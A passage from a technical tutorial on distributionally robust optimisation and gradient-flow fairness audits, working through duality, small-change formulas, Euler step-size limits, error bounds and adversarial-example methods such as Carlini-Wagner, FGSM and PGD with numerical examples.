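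For example, suppose the data hold two people whose losses rise linearly with distance, at rates of 2 and 1, and the budget is $\varepsilon = 0.05$. With penalty weight $\lambda$, each person moves by their slope divided by $2\lambda$. At $\lambda \approx 3.54$ they move 0.28 and 0.14, so their squared distances are 0.08 and 0.02, which average to exactly the budget. The average loss rises by 0.354. Moving both people the same distance would use the same budget but raise the average loss by only 0.335. Any other $\lambda$ gives an overestimate of the largest possible rise, such as 0.375 at $\lambda = 5$.

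The right-hand side is never smaller than the left, because an allowed distribution's average loss equals its average penalised loss plus $\lambda$ times its average cost. The first part can't exceed the average of the individual maxima, and the second can't exceed $\lambda\varepsilon$. Equality is harder to show. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) derives it from the fact that the worst-case loss is a concave function of the budget, which holds because the auditor can split the probability between two plans. A concave curve is determined by its tangent lines, and $\lambda$ is the slope of the tangent at $\varepsilon$, the rate at which the worst-case loss grows with the budget. The loss itself doesn't have to be concave.

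Blanchet and Murthy assume that only identical inputs are at distance zero, but a fair metric is designed to also assign distance zero to inputs that differ only along the sensitive subspace. Zhang and colleagues' proof requires only that moving an input to itself has zero cost, plus a technical measurability condition, and it allows infinite costs. The formula therefore still holds when changes along the sensitive subspace have zero cost and label changes have infinite cost.

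In practice, auditors usually skip the outer minimisation. They choose $\lambda$ and, for each example, try to maximise

$$\ell(f(x),y_i)-\lambda d^2(x,x_i).$$

Auditors can work out the budget afterwards by averaging the squared distances between the counterparts and their originals. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) shows that if every counterpart is a true maximiser of the objective, the average loss at the counterparts is exactly the worst case for that budget. If the search falls short, the average is only a lower bound on the worst case, because the counterparts still form one of the distributions the budget allows.

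### The solution for small changes

When $\lambda$ is large, counterparts stay close to their originals and the loss is nearly a straight line over the distance they move. Write $\delta$ for the change in the input, $g$ for the gradient of the loss at the original, and $d^2 = \delta^\top M\delta$ for a Mahalanobis distance. The auditor then maximises

$$g^\top\delta - \lambda\,\delta^\top M\delta.$$

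Setting the derivative $g - 2\lambda M\delta$ to zero gives

$$\delta = \frac{M^{-1}g}{2\lambda}, \qquad \text{rise in loss} = \frac{g^\top M^{-1}g}{2\lambda}.$$

The penalty takes back half of that rise, so the penalised objective goes up by $g^\top M^{-1}g/(4\lambda)$.

Suppose the model that gives the loan applicant's true label a probability of 0.80 is a logistic regression with weights of 1 and 2 on two features. Suppose also that the metric multiplies the squared change in the first feature, which tracks sex, by 0.1 and the squared change in the second by 1. For cross-entropy, the gradient is the weight vector times $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the true label, so $g = (-0.2, -0.4)$. At $\lambda = 10$ the shift is $(-0.1, -0.02)$. The loss is half as steep in the first feature, but that feature moves five times as far because the metric penalizes its squared change a tenth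 as much. The formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.028 and that the penalty subtracts 0.014 from the objective.

This model is simple enough to find the best counterpart exactly, without the straight-line approximation:

| Penalty weight λ | Predicted rise in loss | Exact rise | Exact loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0028 | 0.0028 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 1.44 | 7.4 |
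| 1 | 0.28 | 5.37 | 25 |

The formula is good at $\lambda = 100$, tolerable at 10 and useless at 2. The loss gets steeper as the applicant's probability falls, so each move increases the gain from the next. Maity and colleagues used a tolerance of 1.25 in their simulation. By that standard, this applicant's ratio is acceptable at $\lambda = 10$ but nearly six times the tolerance at $\lambda = 2$, with the same model and metric, so a loss ratio means little unless the auditor also reports $\lambda$.

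The scale of the loss also affects which counterparts the search finds, because the objective subtracts a distance penalty from the loss. An auditor who doubles the loss must also double $\lambda$ and halve the flow time to get the same counterparts. Maity and colleagues say an advantage of the loss ratio is that multiplying the loss by a constant doesn't change the ratio's interpretation, which is true once the counterparts are fixed.

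### Directions that cost nothing

The small-change formula divides by $M$, which is impossible if movement in some direction counts as zero distance, as it does under the sensitive-subspace metric. If the gradient has any component along such a direction, moving that way raises the loss without adding to the penalty, so the straight-line objective has no maximum.

An auditor might try to repair the formula by adding a small penalty, $\kappa$, on movement along the free direction, which was $(0.8, 0.6)$ in the earlier example with weekly hours and education. Suppose a model scores people on hours alone, with a weight of 1, and gives an applicant's true label a probability of 0.80. The slope of her loss along the free direction is −0.16. At $\lambda = 10$ she moves $0.16/(20\kappa)$ along it, which is 0.8 standard deviations if $\kappa = 0.01$, 8 if it is 0.001, and 80 if it is 0.0001. The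 result depends almost entirely on $\kappa$, an arbitrary value the auditor added to avoid dividing by zero.

Using the exact loss doesn't stop the counterpart from moving forever, because cross-entropy keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the wrong answer. Only the limits of the input space, such as the number of hours in a week, stop it. The ideal question also allows every free move, even with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0$, so an unfair model's worst-case loss is already above its average loss at that budget. If the gradient has no component along the free directions, the auditor can apply the formula to the remaining directions as usual.

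### When the objective has a single peak

A larger penalty also makes the true maximum easier to find. The squared-distance penalty curves the objective downwards, while the loss may curve it upwards. If the downward curvature is larger everywhere, the objective is concave and has a single peak, which gradient ascent will reach. This happens when $2\lambda M$ exceeds the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at every input. For plain squared distance, $\lambda$ must be more than half the largest curvature of the loss.

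For the logistic model in the table, the threshold is $w^\top M^{-1}w/8 = 1.75$, where $w$ is the weight vector. If the penalty weight is below this threshold, the auditor can miss most of the problem. For example, with a penalty weight of 1, an uphill search from the record of another applicant, whose probability is 0.95, stops where the probability is 0.91 and the loss ratio is 1.8. The objective has a higher peak 1.8 units from her record under the fair metric, where the probability is 0.02 and the loss ratio is about 80. The search would have to go downhill to reach that peak.

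Sinha and colleagues built a training method around the concave case. For each training example it runs gradient ascent on the penalised objective, then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss at the counterpart. If the loss is smooth and the penalty is above the threshold, they can guarantee three things:

- Gradient ascent closes in on the true counterpart at a geometric rate.
- Training approaches a stationary point (where the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero) about as fast as ordinary training does, apart from a fixed error if the counterparts are inexact.
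- With high probability, the worst-case average loss over the whole population is at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ plus the average penalised maximum on the training data, plus a statistical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

The last guarantee holds for any budget but is tightest at the budget the counterparts use. Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical term may be too large for security-critical work. An auditor can drop that term and bound the worst case for a particular set of test examples, but this bound also depends on finding the true maxima.

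The smoothness requirement is restrictive because many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so their slope jumps at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst-case change for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all cases unless P = NP. They recommend smooth units instead. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained a smooth network with a penalty weight of about 0.37, and the objective was concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved the weight, it stopped being concave for more than 10% of the images. They say their method becomes "a heuristic just like the other approaches" when the changes are large.

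Fairness audits fall outside these guarantees for a different reason. The theory requires the distance penalty to grow in every direction, but movement within the sensitive subspace adds no distance, so no value of $\lambda$ can make the objective concave there. For a logistic model, the loss curves upwards in every direction the model uses, so the objective can be concave only if the model ignores the sensitive subspace, in which case the auditor has nothing to find there.

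There are other ways to deal with multiple peaks. If the number of possible records is finite, the auditor can compare the objective at all of them, which is why the test of Xue and colleagues assumes a finite input space. Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, add random noise to the ascent to draw a range of harmful inputs around each original. Without the noise, their update reduces to that of Sinha and colleagues. One of their variants also deletes some samples and duplicates others, which helps the search leave minor peaks.

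### A penalty or a hard limit

Robustness researchers more often set a hard limit on how far each input may move. Their $\varepsilon$ is usually the distance itself, so a limit of 0.1 corresponds to 0.01 in the squared units above. To keep the two apart, call the limit $r$. To first order, the largest possible rise in loss is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} g^\top\delta = r\,\|g\|_*,$$

where the dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the steepest rise available per unit of distance. For a Mahalanobis distance it is $\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1}g}$. If the limit applies to the largest change in any single feature, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The calculation by Goodfellow and colleagues for a linear model used a per-feature limit of this kind.

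A hard limit and a penalty treat confident predictions differently. A limit moves everyone the full distance, however small their gradient, whereas a penalty moves them a distance proportional to the gradient, so the rise in loss is proportional to the gradient squared. An applicant at 0.99 has a gradient 20 times smaller than the applicant at 0.80, and the table gives the loss ratios that the first-order formulas predict for the two.

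| Applicant's probability | Penalty, λ = 10 | Hard limit, r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.13 | 1.34 |
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 1.37 |

The two applicants look about equally sensitive under the hard limit, as expected, because the model gives their features the same weights. The penalty makes the applicant with the confident prediction look almost insensitive. An audit with a fixed $\lambda$ is therefore most informative about people whose predictions were already uncertain, at least while the changes are small.

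The shared Wasserstein budget produces shifts of the penalised kind, because it sets one price for everybody. Putting the small-change solution into the dual and minimising over $\lambda$ gives

$$\text{rise in average loss} \approx \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|_*^2}.$$

Bartl and colleagues prove this as a limit for small budgets, in a more general form that covers other powers of the distance. In the two-person example, multiplying the root-mean-square slope, 1.58, by $\sqrt{0.05}$, or 0.224, gives 0.354 again. With a hard limit on how far each person can move, the multiplier is the average slope, 1.5, which gives the 0.335 from moving both the same distance. Bartl and colleagues also show that, to first order, the worst distribution shifts each point along its own gradient. Their assumptions allow an infinite penalty for moving in some directions, so labels can stay fixed,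 but they don't allow a zero penalty in any direction.

Bartl and colleagues propose this averaged gradient as a measure of a neural network's robustness that does not depend on the architecture or on any particular attack. It takes little compute, since the auditor needs one gradient per example and no counterparts. But it measures only the slope at the original inputs, so it would miss the distant peak of the applicant at 0.95. *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (2026) extends this kind of expansion beyond the first order.

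Another fair objection to worst-case loss is that it penalizes a model for cases no model could handle. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, instead study regret, which is the model's loss on the shifted data minus the loss of the best model for those data. If one model is the unique best on the original data, then under their smoothness conditions its worst-case regret doesn't rise at first order as the budget grows, although its worst-case loss generally does. So a small rise in loss doesn't prove that a better model was available. But regret is much harder to compute, and they show that computing it is NP-hard even for some simple piecewise-linear losses. The objection is also weaker for free directions, because a model that ignored them would do exactly as well on the counterpart as on the original.

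### Why the search needs a smooth loss

An auditor of a lending model may care more about wrong decisions than about cross-entropy. The natural measure of these is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. But its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search would never leave the original record.

The 0-1 problem has a simple solution in theory. Blanchet and Murthy show that, in the worst case, a correctly classified input moves to the nearest point that the model misclassifies if the transport cost is below $1/\lambda$, and otherwise stays put. In the model behind the first table, the applicant at 0.80 is at a squared distance of 0.137 from the decision boundary, so she moves only if $\lambda$ is below about 7.3. Finding the nearest misclassified point takes one line of algebra for a linear model but is a hard search problem for a deep network. Maity and colleagues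 therefore always search with a smooth loss, even in the version of their test that counts errors at the end.

The substitute isn't perfect. Cross-entropy goes on rising after the decision has flipped, so the search may keep pushing someone who is already misclassified. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, designed an attack on image classifiers that avoids this. It looks for an altered image $x'$ that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class, by minimising

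$$\|x'-x\|^2 + c\cdot h(x').$$

One choice for $h$ is the network's highest score for any other class minus its score for the chosen class, or zero if the chosen class scores highest. As *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains, once the attack succeeds, $h$ is zero and only the distance is left to reduce, so the search moves the image back towards the original. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which describes a software library for such attacks, uses a binary search to find the smallest $c$ that works for each image.

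Dividing the expression by $c$ shows that $1/c$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The audit keeps $\lambda$ fixed for everybody and reports how much the loss rises, while Carlini and Wagner adjust it for each image and report the distance to the nearest error. For the applicant at 0.80, a perfect search by their method would return a distance of 0.37, the square root of 0.137.

Their results also show how much the choice of objective can matter. A defence called defensive distillation had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attacks succeeded every time, so the network was just as vulnerable with the defence, and the earlier searches had failed to show it.

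However, the distance to the nearest error is a poor measure under a fair metric with free directions. If a linear model puts any weight on a free direction, every correct prediction has an error at distance zero, provided the features can vary far enough. A model that depends slightly on sex would get the same score as one that depends on it heavily. We can distinguish the two by fixing $\lambda$ and stopping the search after a set time, because the loss rises more slowly for the model with the slight dependence.

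## Running the gradient flow

Maity and colleagues find a counterpart by starting at a real example and following the gradient of the penalised loss for a fixed time. If the example has input $x_0$ and label $y_0$, the moving input $X(t)$ obeys

$$\dot X(t) = \nabla_x\big\{\ell(f(X(t)),y_0) - \lambda d^2(X(t),x_0)\big\}, \qquad X(0)=x_0.$$

The dot means rate of change with respect to $t$, the time the search has run, so the input's velocity always equals the gradient. At $t=0$ the penalty is flat, so the input first moves in the direction that increases the loss fastest. As it moves away from its starting point, the penalty pulls it back in every direction that adds distance and has no effect in the free directions.

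The search stops at flow time $T$, and the point it has reached is the counterpart. The unfair map is the rule that sends each example to that point:

$$\Phi(x_0,y_0) = X(T).$$

This defines something only if exactly one path leaves each example. Maity and colleagues guarantee that by assuming that the right-hand side of the equation, call it $g$, is Lipschitz:

$$\|g(a)-g(b)\|_2 \le L\,\|a-b\|_2 \quad\text{for all inputs } a, b.$$

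In *Continuous vs. Discrete Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*, Elkabetz and Cohen (2021) study the same kind of flow in training, using a standard theorem that requires the condition to hold only locally. The theorem then guarantees a single path, which continues forever unless it runs off to infinity in finite time. A logistic model with cross-entropy loss and a squared Mahalanobis penalty satisfies both versions of the condition. A ReLU network generally satisfies neither, because its slope jumps. If an input sits exactly at the bottom of a V-shaped crease in the loss, both left and right are uphill, so the equation doesn't determine a single path.

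Maity and colleagues also call the map one-to-one, but this doesn't follow, because the equation differs between examples. The search lowers the score of an applicant with label 1 and raises the score of one with label 0, so the two can reach the same point. The test doesn't need the map to be one-to-one.

### Why the loss can't end up lower

Write $J(x) = \ell(f(x),y_0) - \lambda d^2(x,x_0)$ for the penalised loss. By the chain rule, along the path,

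$$\frac{d}{dt}J(X(t)) = \nabla J(X(t))\cdot\dot X(t) = \|\nabla J(X(t))\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So $J$ never falls. At the start the distance is zero and $J$ equals the ordinary loss, which gives

$$\ell(f(x_0),y_0) \;\le\; \ell(f(X(T)),y_0) - \lambda d^2(X(T),x_0) \;\le\; \ell(f(X(T)),y_0).$$

Every loss ratio is therefore at least 1, as long as the starting loss isn't zero. (The version that Maity and colleagues print omits the $\lambda$, which is harmless if $\lambda \ge 1$, as in all the settings they report.) The ordinary loss can fall along the way, since the path can drift back towards the original, but it can't end below its starting value.

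The same calculation limits how far the input can travel. The integral of $\|\dot X\|^2$ over the run equals the total rise in $J$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$\|X(T)-x_0\|_2^2 \;\le\; T\,\big[J(X(T))-J(x_0)\big].$$

The distance here is ordinary Euclidean distance, so the limit also applies in free directions, where the fair metric imposes no limit. An input can move far in a short time only if its loss increases a lot along the way.

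### A path instead of a maximum

The dual problem in the previous section is to find the input that maximises $J$. For most models $J$ has many peaks, so the point an auditor reaches after a few gradient steps may not be the maximum. People who use such searches in training usually ignore this difference, but an auditor who wants to control the chance of a false accusation can't ignore it, because the existing statistical theory assumes the true maximum.

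Maity and colleagues instead define the counterpart as the end of the path, so the theory describes what the program computes, up to a numerical error that shrinks with the step size. They give two reasons for preferring this definition. First, it is tractable, because following an equation forward from a known starting point is a routine problem with well-understood software. Their study of the Adult income dataset uses 500 gradient evaluations for each of about 9,000 test records, or about 4.5 million per model, which takes little compute for the small networks involved. Second, it is reproducible, since two auditors who agree on the equation and on $T$ should get the same counterpart.

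An auditor in IBM's *inFairness.auditor* package shows why reproducibility matters. Its stated target is the maximiser of this same penalised loss. The user sets the number of steps, the learning rate and the range of the random starting noise, which is −0.1 to 0.1 by default. If a logistic model gives an applicant's true label a probability of 0.73 and puts a weight of 2 on a free feature, noise of that size in that feature alone can put the loss ratio anywhere from 0.84 to 1.18 before the search takes a step.

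The package also has another auditor, which maximises the change in the output instead of the loss. This auditor does need the noise, because the change is smallest at the original, so a smooth measure of it has zero gradient there. By default, IBM's code for this auditor takes plain gradient steps in a full audit but uses Adam when the user asks only for the counterparts. Adam, an optimiser, divides each feature's step by the recent size of its gradient, so a feature with a tenth of the weight moves about as fast as the others. IBM nevertheless describes the resulting loss ratios as coming from a "gradient flow attack".

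Maity and colleagues give up power, the chance of catching a model that is unfair. The flow can get stuck on a minor peak, as it would for the applicant at 0.95 in the previous section. A model can also be flat near the applicant and steep farther away, for example because it lowers people's scores only once some proxy for sex passes a threshold. The flow then barely moves in the time allowed, and the applicant's loss ratio stays near 1.

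### Taking steps

A computer can't follow a continuous path exactly. The simplest approximation is the forward Euler method, which moves in a straight line along the current gradient for a short time, then recomputes the gradient.

```
input:  model f, loss ℓ, distance d, penalty weight λ,
        example (x0, y0), step sizes η1, ..., ηN

x ← x0
for k = 1, ..., N:
    g ← gradient in x of  ℓ(f(x), y0) − λ d²(x, x0)
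    x ← x + ηk · g
return x          # flow time T = η1 + ... + ηN
```

Heath (2002), in *Scientific Computing*, gives an example of how errors carry over from one step to the next. The equation $y' = y$ with $y(0)=1$ has the solution $e^t$. Two Euler steps of 0.5 give 1.5 and then 2.25, but the true values are 1.649 and 2.718. The first step lands on a different solution of the same equation, one that starts lower, and the second step follows that solution and adds its own error. Earlier errors grow if neighbouring solutions spread apart and shrink if they come together.

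An auditor who copies the algorithm from Maity and colleagues' appendix should note that $T$ is the number of steps there but the stopping time in their equations. The "T=500" they report for Adult means 500 steps of 0.01, a flow time of 5.

The appendix also subtracts $\lambda d$, where their equations have $\lambda d^2$, which changes the search. The squared distance pulls the input back harder the farther it has moved, whereas the plain distance pulls with the same force $\lambda$ everywhere. With $\lambda = 50$ and steps of 0.01, the plain distance would pull the input back half a unit at every step, even if the input had moved only a hundredth of a unit. Its gradient is also undefined at the starting point (zero divided by zero). They surely intended the squared version.

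### How large a step can be

Take a direction in which the metric counts movement in full, as the projection metric does for everything outside the sensitive subspace. Let $u$ be the displacement from the original in that direction and $s$ the slope of the loss along it. The penalty is $\lambda u^2$, so one Euler step gives

$$u_{k+1} = (1-2\eta\lambda)\,u_k + \eta s.$$

If $s$ stays roughly constant, the displacement settles at $s/(2\lambda)$, the small-change solution from the previous section, and each step multiplies the remaining gap by $1-2\eta\lambda$. The gap shrinks only if that multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires

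$$\eta < \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

With a step size below $1/(2\lambda)$, the displacement approaches its final value from one side. Between $1/(2\lambda)$ and $1/\lambda$, it overshoots and alternates from side to side but still settles. Above $1/\lambda$, it overshoots by more each time. This follows from Heath's general rule for Euler's method that if deviations decay at rate $r$, the step must be smaller than $2/r$. Here $r = 2\lambda$, so the limit is $1/\lambda$. If the metric multiplies the squared distance in some direction by $w$, then $\lambda w$ replaces $\lambda$ in that direction, so the direction with the largest $w$ limits the step size for the whole search.

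The published settings look alike until one works out the last three rows of this table, where $k$ is the step number.

| | Adult | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight λ | 50 | 100 |
| Number of steps | 500 | 400 |
| Step size | 0.01 | $0.02/k^{2/3}$ |
| Limit 1/λ | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Multiplier 1 − 2ηλ | 0 throughout | −3, −1.5, −0.9, … , 0 at step 8 |
| Flow time T | 5 | 0.39 |

The Adult setting is favorable because its multiplier is zero, so each step replaces the old displacement with $s/(2\lambda)$, computed from the latest slope.

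The first two steps of the simulation, 0.02 and about 0.0126, exceed the limit. The first carries the input to four times its final displacement, and the second leaves it on the other side of its final position, with a gap of about 4.6 times that displacement. As the steps get smaller, the gap shrinks, and at step 8 the multiplier is exactly zero, which removes the gap. The overshoot is small in any case, since the final displacement is only $s/200$. But if an auditor kept the first step size for all 400 steps, the gap would triple at each step and the search would diverge.

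The proof above holds only for the exact flow, so a step that is too large can also break its guarantee. Euler steps cannot lower $J$ if $\eta \le 2/L$, which is nearly the same condition, since $L$ is usually a little above $2\lambda$. If the search started at the original example, a computed loss ratio below 1 is therefore a warning that the steps are too large.

The limit makes a large penalty expensive. Reaching flow time $T$ with equal steps takes more than $\lambda T$ of them, or over 250 for Adult, even if the loss itself changes so slowly that a few dozen would do. Numerical analysts call such problems stiff. Heath's remedy is an implicit method, which uses the slope at the end of the step instead of the beginning and usually has to solve an equation to find it. In this audit, only the penalty needs that treatment, and because it is quadratic the equation solves itself:

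$$u_{k+1} = \frac{u_k+\eta s}{1+2\eta\lambda}.$$

This settles at the same $s/(2\lambda)$, but each step now divides the distance to that value by $1+2\eta\lambda$, so it cannot diverge at any step size. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) splits the problem similarly for signed-gradient attacks, approximating the loss by a linear function at each step and imposing the budget exactly.

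### What the error bound is worth

Maity and colleagues prove a bound on the distance between the Euler points $x^{(k)}$ and the true path. In letters that don't clash with the ones already in use,

$$\max_k \|X(t_k)-x^{(k)}\|_2 \;\le\; \frac{h\,B\sqrt p}{2L}\,\big(e^{LT}-1\big),$$

where $h$ is the largest step, $p$ is the number of features and $B$ is a limit on how fast any coordinate of the velocity can change. The proof tracks what happens in one step of size $\eta$. The step adds an error of at most $\eta hB\sqrt p/2$ because the true path bends, and it magnifies the error already there by at most $1+\eta L$, which is no more than $e^{\eta L}$. Multiplying those factors over the whole run gives $e^{LT}$.

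The bound is proportional to $h$, so the auditor can bring the computed counterpart as close to the true one as needed by taking small enough steps. However, the bound is far too loose to estimate the actual error because of the factor $e^{LT}$. The gradient changes at a rate of about $2\lambda$ in a penalised direction, so $L$ is about 100 for Adult. With $T=5$, the factor is $e^{500}$, or roughly $10^{217}$. It is about $10^{34}$ for the simulation.

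$L$ measures how fast the gradient changes but ignores the sign of the change. Neighbouring paths converge along a penalised direction at a rate of about $2\lambda$, but the bound assumes they diverge at that rate. A stronger penalty therefore makes the real error shrink faster while making the bound worse.

Elkabetz and Cohen use a sharper theorem from numerical analysis that keeps the sign. For the audit, let $\mu$ be the largest eigenvalue of $\nabla^2\ell - 2\lambda M$ anywhere near the path, where $M$ is the matrix in the squared distance. This is the objective's strongest upward curvature. If the Euler velocity never differs from the gradient at the same point by more than $\delta$, the error is at most

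$$\delta\,\frac{e^{\mu T}-1}{\mu}.$$

If the objective curves downwards everywhere, $\mu$ is negative and the error stays below $\delta/|\mu|$ however long the flow runs. If $\mu$ is zero, the bound is $\delta T$. Only upward curvature makes the bound grow exponentially, and the penalty never adds upward curvature. In a free direction, $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss. For a logistic model with a weight of 2 on a free feature, this curvature is at most 1, so if no other feature moves, the growth factor at $T=5$ is at most $e^5 \approx 148$.

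A large $\lambda$ still affects $\delta$, because an input that returns quickly also changes velocity quickly. In the Adult run, the first few Euler steps follow the true curve poorly in penalised directions. They reach the right place sooner than the flow does, which is good enough because the audit uses only the end point.

### Flow time is part of the measurement

With $\lambda = 50$, the true flow reaches more than 99% of its final displacement in penalised directions by $t=0.05$, which is 1% of the way through the Adult run. After that, nearly all the movement is along free directions, where only the stopping time limits how far the input moves.

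A logistic model makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the true label is 1, one feature $x_1$ is free and has weight $\theta_1$, and the penalised feature stays fixed. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the model's score in favour of the true label, so the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. The flow moves the feature at the speed

$$\dot x_1 = -\frac{\theta_1}{1+e^{m}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \dot m = \theta_1\dot x_1 = -\frac{\theta_1^2}{1+e^{m}}.$$

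Multiplying by $1+e^m$ and integrating from the starting margin $m_0$ gives

$$m+e^m = m_0+e^{m_0}-\theta_1^2\,t.$$

For an applicant with $m_0=1$, the model initially assigns the true label a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.313. With $\theta_1=2$ and $t=0.25$, the right-hand side is $1+2.718-1=2.718$, so $m$ is about 0.70. The loss rises to 0.403, and the ratio is 1.29. The table gives the results for longer runs and for a model with a tenth of the weight, along with how far the feature has moved in standard deviations.

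| Flow time | Loss ratio, θ₁ = 2 | Feature moved | Loss ratio, θ₁ = 0.2 | Feature moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.29 | 0.15 | 1.002 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 52 | 8.6 | 1.05 | 0.27 |
| 22.4 | 274 | 43 | 1.25 | 1.3 |

Euler's method with steps of 0.01 gives a ratio of about 3.61 at $t=1$, close to the exact value of 3.64. In this example the flow magnifies a small error in the margin at most 3.7 times, because neighbouring paths stop spreading once the model is confidently wrong.

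The ratio itself has no upper limit. When the model is confidently wrong, its loss rises linearly, and with $\theta_1=2$ the ratio grows by nearly 13 per unit of time. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) found a different curve under a hard budget. It tracked image classifiers' losses over 20 steps of projected gradient descent, an attack that moves the input back inside the budget whenever it leaves it. The average loss rose over the early steps and then levelled off. The gradient flow also levels off in penalised directions, but not in free ones.

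The risk of producing impossible records, which Castiglione and colleagues raise as an objection to adversarial tests, therefore grows with $T$. A record that ends 8.6 standard deviations from its starting point probably doesn't describe a real applicant. Maity and colleagues assume in one of their theorems that paths stay inside the input space. They call this assumption mild because the search stops early, but whether a flow time of 5 counts as early depends on the model's weights.

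Stopping the flow at time $T$ acts like the missing penalty. For small movements, a flow with slope $s$ carries the input a distance $sT$ in a free direction, while a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of squared distance would let it go $s/(2\kappa)$. The two agree if $\kappa = 1/(2T)$, so a flow time of 5 acts like a penalty of 0.1. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) gives a precise result of this kind for regression. The estimation risk of a gradient flow stopped at time $t$ is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with a penalty of $1/t$ on the squared coefficients. The auditor therefore still has to choose an arbitrary number, but it is now $T$ instead of the number they might have added to the metric to make the formula work.

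Flow time also affects applicants unevenly. At $t=5$, an applicant with a probability of 0.99 under the model with $\theta_1=2$ has a ratio of only 1.25, while the applicant at 0.73 has a ratio of 52. Her gradient is tiny at first, so she moves little early on. Her ratio is 32 at $t=25$ and over 1,600 at $t=30$, because her starting loss was so small. An average over many applicants can therefore jump when the losses for a group of confident predictions rise sharply.

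The result of the flow depends on the features' units, because flow time enters the formula only through $\theta_1^2t$. If the auditor records the free feature in half standard deviations, its weight drops from 2 to 1, and the ratio at $t=1$ drops from 3.6 to 1.29, even though the model and its predictions haven't changed. The result is therefore reproducible only by someone who uses the same scaling. The true maximum of the penalised loss would stay the same, provided the auditor also converted the metric to the new units.

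Maity and colleagues show that, with enough data, their test keeps the risk of rejecting a fair model low at any $T$, and they advise running the flow for as long as computing resources allow. On Adult, they found that the test rejected the unfair classifiers only once $T$ was large enough. But what counts as fair also changes with $T$. With a tolerance of 1.25, the applicant's ratio under $\theta_1=0.2$ is acceptable at $T=5$ and too high at $T=23$. For her, the largest acceptable weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, from about 1.5 at the simulation's flow time of 0.39 to 0.42 at Adult's 5. (The simulation's passing band also ended near 1.5, but the match is partly luck, since its points don't all start at a margin of 1.) Only a model that ignores the free directions altogether passes at every $T$. Two auditors with different computing resources can therefore hold a model to different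 standards without noticing.

An auditor could instead choose $T$ by how far the counterparts travel. Weigand and colleagues describe a related method that keeps $T$ small enough for the moved data to stay within a budget. A fairness auditor would have to measure the distance in ordinary units, because the fair metric counts free movement as zero. The auditor could then compare that distance with the real gap between groups. In the simulation, the group centres are 3 units apart. Under a weight of 1.4, which the simulation's test accepts, moving the applicant with margin 1 that far in the harmful direction would raise her loss about tenfold. Even a weight of 0.2 would give a ratio of 1.6, but the flow would take until about $t=46$ to move her that far.

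## Other ways to generate counterparts

The gradient flow needs gradients and numerical features, and it returns one counterpart for each example. The table lists other options for auditors who lack gradients, or who want several counterparts or faster results. The last option produces no counterparts, but it is often the only one left when a language model returns only scores.

| Method | Access | What it returns | When to prefer it |
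|---|---|---|---|
| Signed steps | Gradients | One counterpart within a hard limit | Quick checks, especially of robustness |
| Noisy flow | Gradients | Several counterparts per example | The loss has many peaks |
| Learned map | Gradients while training the map | A function that gives a counterpart for any new input | Repeated audits of one model on new people |
| Flip search | Gradients or output probabilities | People whose decision changes with a protected attribute | The auditor wants concrete cases, and the attribute is an input |
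| Score-only group audit | Scores | An estimated gap between groups | A language model behind a paid interface |

### Signed and projected steps

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It moves every feature by the same amount $r$, up or down, whichever raises the loss:

$$x' = x_0 + r\cdot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_0),y_0)\big).$$

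If no feature may change by more than $r$, one gradient is enough to find a counterpart that changes each feature by the full $r$. For the applicant with a predicted probability of 0.80 under the logistic model with weights of 1 and 2, changing each feature by 0.1 lowers the logit by 0.3 and gives a loss ratio of 1.30.

No other change within the limit would raise a logistic model's loss more. A network's gradient can change direction along the way, so the iterated version takes smaller steps of size $\tau$ and recomputes the gradient after each one:

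$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}\big(x_k + \tau\cdot\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(f(x_k),y_0))\big).$$

Clipping brings any feature that has moved more than $r$ back to the limit. This is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD).

Weigand and colleagues identify the continuous path behind these steps. As $\tau$ shrinks, the steps approach a curve whose velocity satisfies

$$\dot X(t) \in \arg\max_{\|v\|_\infty\le 1}\; \nabla_x\ell(f(X(t)),y_0)\cdot v.$$

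This flow increases the loss as fast as possible while changing each feature by at most one unit per unit of time. The iterated method is Euler's method for this flow, and FGSM is a single Euler step of size $r$.

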